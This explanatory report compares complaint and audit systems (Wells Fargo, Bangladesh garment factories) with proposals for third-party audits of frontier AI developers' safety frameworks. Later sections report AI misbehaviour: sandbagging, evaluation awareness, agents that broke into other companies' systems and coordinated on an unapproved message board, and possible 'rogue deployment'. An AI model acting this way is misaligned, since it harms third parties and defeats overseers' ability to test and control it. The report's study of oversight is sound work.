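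The data came from NAVEX, the leading hotline vendor, so the findings may not apply to companies that run their own systems or have none. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its advertisement for the white paper *Whistleblowing & Corporate Reputation* links active hotlines to as many as 46 percent fewer negative news stories and up to $8 million less in fines. That interest doesn't make the study wrong, but other researchers can't easily recheck it because the data are confidential.

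### Following complainants for retaliation

It is difficult to establish whether a company has punished people who complained, as a review at Wells Fargo shows. The bank's outside employment lawyers reviewed files on 885 employees. They included employees who had called the hotline between January 2011 and October 2016, given a name and faced disciplinary action within 12 months. They also included people who claimed in the media, in the month after the bank's 2016 settlements, that it had retaliated against them.

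The employment lawyers marked eight files as raising "concerns". Shearman & Sterling, the law firm working for the independent directors, was still re-examining those files and ten others when the directors published their findings. It had found no pattern of retaliation so far, but it described its review as limited and unfinished. Only three of the 11 former employees it asked for interviews agreed.

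The search left out anonymous callers, even though their managers may have guessed who they were. It looked for disciplinary action, so it would have missed someone who lost a promotion or was moved to a worse shift. The bank's own lawyers also did the first sorting, which left the directors' firm with 18 of the 885 files to re-examine in this part of the review.

There was also no comparison with similar employees who had not called. Suppose a company has 200 named complainants and 20 of them lose their jobs within a year, while the usual rate for people in the same jobs is 5 percent. That is twice the expected ten, and chance alone would produce 20 or more less than 1 percent of the time. If the company has only 20 complainants and two lose their jobs, that is also double the usual rate, but chance would produce two or more about 26 percent of the time. Retaliation at a small company can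 therefore be hard to detect from the figures, and an assessor there has to rely more on the details of each case.

Even a clear difference wouldn't prove retaliation, because people already in conflict with a manager may be more likely both to complain and to leave. Comparing performance reviews from before and after the complaint can help. The case of a worker whose ratings were good for five years and fell a month after the complaint deserves a closer look than that of a worker whose ratings were already falling.

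An assessor could contact complainants three months, one year and two years after they complain, and ask about pay, duties and promotion as well as dismissal. Someone outside management should hold the contact list, since a leaked list would identify everyone who had complained.

### Published outcomes in Bangladesh

Few grievance mechanisms publish enough for outsiders to check whether complaints are resolved and complainants protected. One exception is the mechanism for garment factories in Bangladesh. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding safety agreement, now part of the International Accord. The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), a body set up by the local garment industry, brands and unions, has run the agreement's complaints mechanism since June 2020. Its staff investigate complaints and check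 that factories deliver the remedy. A factory that refuses can eventually lose its business with the brands.

The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC) publishes short accounts of individual cases in its *Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism*. In one from February 2024, a union federation complained that a factory, Tech Max, had told a worker to resign for taking two days of sick leave. Two RSC staff visited unannounced and found evidence supporting the allegation, and the RSC then confirmed that the factory had reinstated the worker. An outsider could, in principle, check this account with the federation.

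The accounts also show that counting complaints by outcome label can hide differences between them. Two complaints from the same week have the status "Withdrawn". In one, the worker had already received the money owed. In the other, a worker who had alleged sexual harassment by a manager told the RSC that they did not wish to proceed. The published account gives no reason, and the RSC withheld the factory's name.

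The totals in the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report October 2025* (2025) go back to October 2014:

| Complaints to 31 October 2025 | Safety and health | Other | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received | 4,047 | 8,762 | 12,809 |
| Closed | 3,705 | 8,671 | 12,376 |
| Pending | 342 | 91 | 433 |

The figures are at least consistent, since complaints received minus complaints closed equals complaints pending in every column. But 68 percent of complaints were not about safety but about other issues, such as unpaid wages. The RSC normally forwards these to factory managers, brands and unions without investigating them, so for these complaints "closed" may mean only "forwarded".

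The results for safety complaints are more informative. The RSC closed 54 in October 2025. It resolved 38 and did not uphold four, while complainants withdrew ten. The other two involved a factory that had closed and a factory outside the programme. At that pace, the pending safety complaints would take more than six months to clear. The RSC promises to protect complainants from reprisals, but its monthly complaint figures do not include the number of reprisals.

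The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report finds Accord's independent complaint mechanism protects workers* (2019) summarises an outside review that found the mechanism independent and responsive. The review drew on complaint records and interviews with workers, but this evidence is old and predates the RSC's takeover.

The main gap is the narrow scope. In a seven-month pilot in 2024, the RSC also handled complaints about matters such as wages, child labour and discrimination at 503 factories. Of 330 eligible complaints, it fully resolved 139 (42 percent) and partly resolved 46, and 12 were settled elsewhere. The remaining 133 (40 percent) were still unresolved when the pilot ended, and the RSC handed them to brands.

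The Accord planned to expand the mechanism permanently from 16 November 2025. A week before that date, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association told its member factories not to answer RSC requests about complaints unrelated to safety, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). By February 2026 the expansion was on hold and a slower rollout was planned, according to an update to International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025). The dispute shows how much the mechanism depends on factories' cooperation, even when brands and unions support it.

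At the end of August 2026, the Bangladesh agreement covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers. It expires on 31 December 2026, and the parties were preparing to negotiate its renewal, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*.

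## How a third party could check compliance with an AI safety framework

No established profession audits AI developers the way social auditors inspect factories, but two papers propose ways to do it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits of a developer's safety and security. "Frontier" AI here means the most capable general-purpose systems.

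Both proposals draw on practice in other industries, and nobody has tested either with an experiment like the one in Gujarat. Both have contributors from organisations that could be hired as assessors, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These contributors know the field well, but their organisations could benefit from demand for outside checks.

### The compliance-review proposal

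Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an *adequacy review*, which would assess whether the framework and the way the developer carries it out are good enough to control the risks.

The paper finds that no single type of firm has all the skills for a compliance review. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience with compliance work and confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience with compliance reviews. Law firms are good at interviewing, and legal privilege can protect their findings, but it could also keep them from the public. The paper therefore suggests that firms work together. For example, an accounting firm could hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor.

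The paper sorts the information a reviewer could see into four tiers. Suppose a developer promises that a safety committee will approve every release. Each tier could help to test a different part of that promise:

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Whether the committee exists and who sits on it |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval e-mails | Whether it approved a particular release |
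| Operational | Staff interviews, attending meetings | Whether members had time to read the test results |
| Technical | System logs, the model itself | Whether the developer released the version that the committee approved |

The reviewer also has to decide how to judge compliance. The method that takes the least work is to grade each promise as the developer wrote it, but two reviewers could easily disagree about a vague promise. A more precise method is to translate each promise into specific controls and test a random selection of them. The paper gives the example of keeping a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, accurate after release. The controls might require the developer to name two people to monitor the safety case, review the threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release.

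A weakness of this method is that the developer, or a firm it hires, writes the controls, whereas in factory audits the scheme owner writes the criteria. A developer could choose controls that are easy to pass, and its staff could hold every quarterly review without correcting an outdated safety case. The reviewer should therefore check design effectiveness before testing whether the controls operate.

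Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, and a developer can mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Use a light set of controls | Use a detailed set of controls |
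| Publication | Only that a review took place | The overall result, with a private summary for key outsiders | A summary, with private details for key outsiders |
| Response to noncompliance | No delays | Delay certain work until a few key areas comply | Delay certain work until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Frequency | When the developer chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing about compliance from the minimalist package. The reviewer would see mainly how the developer intends to govern itself, and the developer could announce the review without disclosing a failing result. The package might still be useful as practice. The more ambitious package is the least demanding one that could show whether staff followed the procedures, and according to the paper, it is feasible for a leading developer's first review.

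Reviews would probably increase compliance, according to the paper, based partly on research in other settings that found employees perform better when they anticipate an audit. Reviews could also inform directors, who may not know what happens inside technical teams, and reassure competitors. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so one developer's failure to follow its framework can affect another's decisions.

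Staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. But they may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or would lose money if a release were delayed. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may legally disclose.

### One clause, worked through

A reviewer has to decide a lot before testing anything, as a clause in the 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause, under which capability and alignment evaluations will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and alignment evaluations test whether it behaves as its developer intends. The review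 below is hypothetical and implies nothing about Anthropic's actual conduct.

It is easiest to start by ignoring the words "as appropriate". The developer has then promised both internal and external evaluations, and a reviewer could plan the work like this:

| Part of the review | Plan |
|---|---|
| Criterion | For each model that the framework covers, the developer's staff and an outside party both completed the evaluations before the decision to use or release it |
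| Evidence | A full list of models, contracts with outside evaluators, dated results and the record of each decision |
| Interviewees | Staff who ran the tests, the person who approved the release and the outside evaluators, all interviewed separately |
| Sample | Every model, and a random selection of individual test results |

The criterion already interprets the clause, because it sets a deadline and the clause does not. An evaluation completed a month after release would satisfy the clause's wording but could not have informed the decision to release. The reviewer should state this interpretation in the report and, ideally, agree on it with the developer beforehand.

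Suppose the framework covered 12 models that year, including four used only by the developer's staff. If one of the 12 had no external evaluation, a random sample of four models would miss it two-thirds of the time, so the reviewer should check all 12. Sampling is more useful for checking individual test results. If the developer reports 200 test results and ten have no underlying records, a random sample of 51 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten.

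The reviewer might then reach any of these findings:

- **Compliant:** all 12 models had both kinds of evaluation in time.
- **Partly compliant:** an outside evaluator tested an early version of one model, and the developer changed it substantially before release.
- **Noncompliant:** one model had no external evaluation.
- **Unable to determine:** the developer can't produce dated results.

The third finding no longer follows once "as appropriate" is restored. The developer can reply that an external evaluation of that model was not appropriate, and the reviewer has no basis in the clause for disagreeing. The reviewer can still ask who made that judgement, when and on what grounds. A note explaining that the model was weaker than one outsiders had already tested would be good evidence of compliance if it was written before release, but poor evidence if it was written after the reviewer asked.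 If nobody recorded a reason, the reviewer should report that the developer had no discernible rule for deciding what was appropriate, which is more informative than a pass or a fail.

OpenAI's wording, which Charnock and colleagues also quote, is slightly easier to test. OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A reviewer can ask evaluation firms whether they were available, but feasibility depends partly on the developer. If the developer allows five days between finishing a model and releasing it, a three-week evaluation is infeasible only because of that schedule.

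Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional wording with if-then commitments. For example, a developer could promise that if a model exceeds a stated score on an internal hacking test, an outside party will test it for at least three weeks before release. A reviewer could check that promise mainly from scores and dates.

#### When the developer changes the clause

A developer can also amend its framework. Suppose that on 1 June it changes "will" to "may" in its commitment to external evaluation. A reviewer who reads only the current text in December would wrongly excuse the developer for missing a model's external evaluation in May. The reviewer therefore needs dated copies of every version to judge each decision against the one in force when it was made.

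Those copies can be hard to get. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text without giving it a new version label. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu also checked whether developers disclosed each material change in their own accounts of the revisions. Developers did not fully identify 64 percent of the changes, including 30 percent that they did not mention at all. They were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, failing to fully identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

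These percentages are approximate because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person independently checked Zhu's judgements. Developers may also have good reason to weaken a commitment, such as by dropping an obsolete test. But the pattern is strong enough that a reviewer should compare the versions directly instead of relying on the developer's summary. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies of its revisions, while xAI published no account of any of the four revisions in Zhu's collection.

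A compliance report should list the commitments that the developer has weakened or removed since the previous review. Otherwise, a developer that deletes a commitment just before breaking it will look as compliant as one that keeps it.

### Auditing the whole developer

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing more broadly than checking compliance with a framework. In their definition, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Those standards can come from laws and industry practice as well as the developer's own policies. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

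The scope extends beyond released products because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the company. The paper calls this an *abstraction error*. For example:

- The auditor tests the well-guarded public model, while staff use another model with fewer restrictions.
- The developer relaxes a safety filter after the test.
- A model that behaves safely in conversation causes harm when the developer connects it to other software.
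- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and run it without the safeguards.

Auditors would examine the developer's computing hardware and decision-making. Records of computing use may point to a large training run that nobody told them about.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor has to take on trust:

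| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks. The auditor queries several versions of one system, can switch off some safeguards and sees a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment |
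| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. The auditor gets partial access to the models' inner workings, sees test logs and decision records, and interviews staff across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor has full access to all models and can examine any process | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems |
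| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several teams inspect hardware, use tamper-evident logs and make unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-tested encryption |

The difference between levels matters even for the Anthropic clause. An AAL-1 auditor would largely have to accept the developer's list of models. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list with computing records, but would probably have to trust that the records were complete. An auditor would need AAL-3 or higher to be reasonably confident that no major model was missing.

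Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very uncertain about both. They acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

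The levels specify the auditor's access and effort, but the confidence attached to each is a judgement. Nobody has measured how many faults an AAL-2 audit finds that an AAL-1 audit misses. Two teams could measure this by independently auditing the same developer, one at each level, and comparing their findings. Repeating an audit at the same level would show how far the result depends on the auditor, which the paper says an oversight body should examine.

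### Confirming a result or testing it another way

An assessor can check a developer's conclusion by examining how the developer reached it or by running different tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, calls these *confirmation* and *robustness*.

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 percent on a biology test. A model scores 57 percent, and the developer releases it without them. An assessor could repeat the test, which might expose a scoring error. They could also review the method and might find that the questions measure textbook knowledge instead of the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. Or they could read the developer's full argument and might find that the developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

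Each of these checks can miss problems that another would catch. Repeating a badly designed test will produce the same misleading score, and reviewing only the design won't reveal that a computer marked the answers wrongly. Repeating a test exactly is also difficult, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and the developer may not be able to share everything the assessor needs.

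A model's score also depends partly on chance. If the test has 100 questions, a score of 57 percent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it gives little assurance that the model is below 60 percent. An assessor who only checked that the developer had calculated the score correctly would miss this.

To test robustness, the assessor might give the model a long practical task instead of short questions, or try to get round its safeguards as a criminal would. This is closer to the back-checks in Gujarat, but the result depends heavily on the assessor's skill. If the assessor fails to break the safeguards, they may be strong, or the assessor may have lacked time or imagination.

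The Frontier Model Forum also describes *supplementation*, in which outside specialists help a developer run its own tests. A biologist who writes better test questions improves the evaluation but has not independently checked the developer's conclusion. Readers of a developer's safety report therefore need to know what the specialists did as well as who they were.

### Procedural and substantive compliance

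In the biology example, the developer ran the promised test, compared the score with its threshold and applied its rule. Carrying out every promised step is *procedural compliance*. *Substantive compliance* means that the promised result also holds, for instance that the model really is below the dangerous level. If an independent team questions the same model more effectively and it scores 75 percent, the developer followed its procedure but reached the wrong conclusion about risk.

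The developer may have asked the questions badly. A harder problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. A compliance reviewer who checks dates, signatures and scores would find nothing wrong in either case.

A developer might skip a promised test of a model that turns out to be harmless. That is still a breach, and people who get away with it may later skip a test that matters. An assessor should report separately on whether the developer followed its procedures and whether it kept the risk low, because a single grade would hide which of the two failed.

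Penalties that apply only to procedure can discourage strong commitments. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post about a New York law, argues that punishing developers for violating their own frameworks rewards those who write frameworks that are hard to violate. Zhu's finding that most changes weakened a commitment is consistent with this, but doesn't show that developers made the changes to avoid penalties. Without the penalties, however, developers could make strong promises and ignore them.

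Reviewing a framework's adequacy alongside the company's compliance with it would reveal a weak framework, but it is hard to choose a standard for adequacy. Gujarat's auditors could compare a chimney's emissions with a legal limit, whereas Brundage and colleagues find few substantive safety standards in existing AI regulation and no generally accepted, detailed criteria for audits. Until such standards exist, judgments of adequacy will depend heavily on the experts who make them, so those experts need to explain their reasoning.

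Testing only the model leaves the opposite gap, because it reveals little about whether staff followed the procedures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, sets conditions for independence and access but does not require access to the development process, the code or the people involved. An evaluator can therefore meet the standard without being able to check a promise about who approves a release. The paper also raises the question of whether auditors should test how well the people involved in development understand the systems. A manager who signs every required form without understanding the test results has followed the procedure, but the signatures provide little assurance that the manager properly considered those results.

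### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

A third party could use the main methods of factory audits, including turning promises into criteria, comparing independent records and interviewing staff in private. But the AI industry differs from manufacturing in ways that make some of the problems with auditing worse.

**There are very few developers.** Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with a published framework in May 2025. Independence rules in other fields often treat it as a concern when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20 percent from each, and would need at least 11 to keep each below 10 percent. A large accounting firm could stay under these limits because it has other business, but a specialist evaluation firm might not. The small number of developers also makes it hard to test reforms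 by experiment. Researchers in Gujarat could compare hundreds of plants, but a trial with six developers in each group would detect only a very large effect.

Because there are few AI developers, assessors could examine all of them every year, whereas assessors in factory schemes have to choose among thousands of sites.

**AI systems can be kept secret and changed quickly.** A developer can keep an entire model secret more easily than a manufacturer can hide a factory. It can also change a public model in an afternoon by adjusting its instructions or filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state which model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse if these change materially. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine major releases as they happen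 and monitor public systems automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

In one respect, AI models are easier to check than working hours, because an assessor can retest last month's model if the developer has kept a copy and a record of its settings. A framework could require developers to keep both for a fixed period.

Developers could also prepare for a test the way factory managers coach workers. If a developer sees an assessor's questions, it can train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to run tests where the developer can't observe them, and want developers to promise not to train on the questions. Assessors can also add distinctive text to their questions to help detect later whether a model was trained on them.

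**Few people have the expertise.** Checking a fire exit takes some training, but judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge of both AI and biology, a combination the forum describes as rare. Many of those who understand frontier models also own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other specialists participate if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work.

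**Assessors depend on developers for access.** A factory's customer can insist on an audit because it can buy elsewhere. Evaluators of AI models often rely on the developer's goodwill, even when it doesn't pay them. The Gujarat remedies of assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks would reduce the pressure from fees, but an assessor could still fear losing access after a critical report. Assessors would also need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw because it dislikes their findings.

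Even a willing developer may provide too little access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026 in which the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators worked at OpenAI for six days but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a developer refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The RBA already applies a similar rule to factories that fail to produce records.

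### Security, cost and legal risk

Developers have good reason to worry that an assessor might learn how they protect their systems or when they plan to release a product. A leak of model weights could be much more serious. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, recording which files they open, dividing sensitive material among them and showing some documents only in a supervised room.

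Reviewers can also answer many compliance questions without seeing the most sensitive material. To check the Anthropic clause, a reviewer needs contracts, dates, test results and interviews, but not the model's weights. Developers already allow some outside scrutiny of sensitive systems. Anthropic, for example, holds an external certificate for information security.

Charnock and colleagues propose *embedded assessments*, in which assessors usually work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. This lets the developer keep sensitive data on its own premises, although the assessors may overhear things unrelated to their work. The developer could separate them from other teams, limit what they take away and require a waiting period before they join a competitor.

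The harder disagreement is over who decides what assessors need. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide only the minimum information necessary. Charnock and colleagues want developers to provide whatever assessors request, unless they have a specific reason to refuse and explain it to the assessors. The second rule is better for checking compliance, because a developer that chooses the evidence can leave out records of a breach without the assessor knowing they exist.

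Large developers can bear the cost of an audit more easily than small ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. Such audits barely exist yet, and these figures may not include the developer's own staff time. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the review and doing an internal review first. Charnock and colleagues add that standard contracts would save legal work. These measures would reduce the cost, but a small company would still have some expenses that don't shrink with its size.

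A review can also create legal risk. If it shows that managers knew of a danger and did nothing, an injured person could use it as evidence of negligence. Developers may therefore want to keep reports private or remove damaging passages. Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The assessor would control the rest of the report and tell readers whether anything removed was important to the report's conclusions.

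## Which outside checks AI developers have accepted or are required to have

Outsiders have tested AI models for years, and the list in METR's *Featured Research* begins with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. Checks on how developers behave are newer and much less complete. METR's list includes no review of whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and the first US state law to require an independent audit doesn't do so until 2028. For now, outsiders depend on developers' promises, reviews of a few documents and incidents, and evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in late 2026.

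### What developers promise in their frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). One criterion was whether the company involves external auditors. To score well on this criterion, a framework has to provide for outside experts to review the developer's risks, controls and adherence to the framework, ideally with full independence and enough access.

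The score, from 0 to 100 percent, measures how fully the text covers the subject. A framework that barely mentions outside auditors gets 10 percent, one with a structured approach but important gaps gets 50, and one with comprehensive detail gets 90. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Developer | Score | What the framework said about outside checks |
|---|---:|---|
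| G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi | 90% | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework, plus outside advice on assessments of capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | Third-party compliance reviews about once a year, covering procedure but not outcomes |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework |
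| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems and to make its models misbehave |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 10% | Possible use of outside experts, with no commitment to an independent audit |
| Microsoft | 10% | A remark on the value of learning from external review |

Amazon also scored 50 percent, Magic and Naver scored 10, and NVIDIA scored zero.

The single score for "external auditors" covers both tests of a developer's security and safeguards and reviews of its compliance. OpenAI scored 50 percent by promising the tests. Of the developers in the table, only G42 and Anthropic had promised a compliance review.

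G42's first place should be treated with some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scores are too generous. They also scored companies' promises rather than their conduct. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. All 12 developers scored zero on a related criterion, which was whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

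Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's score refers to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which version 3 replaced in February 2026. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic now says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. This is weaker than a promise of a review about once a year, because it sets no deadline for judging whether Anthropic has broken it.

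According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which an advocacy group grades developers, was more favorable to Anthropic, crediting it with commitments to third-party audits. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". The 10 percent scores for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may therefore describe older versions of their frameworks, although the institute's finding about audits gives little reason to expect much higher scores today.

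### Reviews that outsiders have published

METR has published several reviews of developers' safety claims, most of them about Anthropic. The first about Anthropic, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out in October 2025. Anthropic (2025) described the pilot report as practice for obligations that its framework might later impose, and released METR's review alongside an internal one. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it access to their models and credits for using them.

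Three later METR publications give more detail on how the arrangement works in practice: *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and, with a researcher from Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
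|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 will contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions? | Is there a very low risk that the same model will cause one by automating research? | How did OpenAI's agents come to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models? |
| Access | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | Six days on OpenAI's premises |
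| Finding | Yes, but several of Anthropic's arguments were weak | Yes, but Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish it | The agents coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not approved |
| Developer's control over the text | Anthropic could redact or veto it, and METR rephrased one minor point | Anthropic could redact or veto it, and did neither | OpenAI could redact it, and METR marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions |

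The May review shows what an outsider can find by reading the evidence behind a published claim. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff, and it said none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR looked at the survey questions and the follow-up. On the most important question, the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. Five people first chose a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as agreeing with the others. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that accounted for the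 correction.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating dangerous research. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the conclusion passed a robustness check, but the reasoning did poorly on confirmation. Evidence from public use isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, so a reviewer working before release would have had to ask Anthropic for much more information.

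In March, METR's main objection concerned *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model would behave differently elsewhere, just as a tidy factory is weak evidence if its managers knew the date of the audit. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. It also examined the five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. In each case, it thought that disclosure would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. Ordinary readers cannot judge a redaction themselves, so this is one of the more useful checks a reviewer can do for them.

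Anthropic's veto over publication is harder to defend. A nondisclosure agreement allowed it to stop METR from publishing either review. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one never appeared. Both reviews are openly critical, which suggests the veto did not deter METR from criticism, but a less established reviewer might have softened its findings to get them published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

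The main restriction in the OpenAI investigation was on scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, which also covered the period before the attack and the days after. One week of records may be enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but whether managers followed the company's framework when they set up the test depends largely on decisions they made before that week.

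The first two of these reviews assess Anthropic's arguments about risk, and the third reconstructs an incident. None is a compliance review, which would check, for example, whether Anthropic finished each risk report by the date its framework required and whether the right people approved it.

METR also tests models directly, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement because anyone can download the models, but outsiders can't inspect a developer's approval records this way.

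The broadest assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which combined model tests with company information. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The companies could have faced this risk even if they had kept every promise in their frameworks, so the finding does not show whether they kept them.

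Developers that allow reviews also expose themselves to criticism that others avoid. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer is public because Anthropic let METR see the survey. A developer that publishes no risk reports and allows no reviewers has no such errors on record, so counting published criticisms would rank the companies in the wrong order.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Both companies had recently disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

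Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Factories that pay their own auditors create a similar conflict of interest, but Accenture could lose a business partnership as well as a fee.

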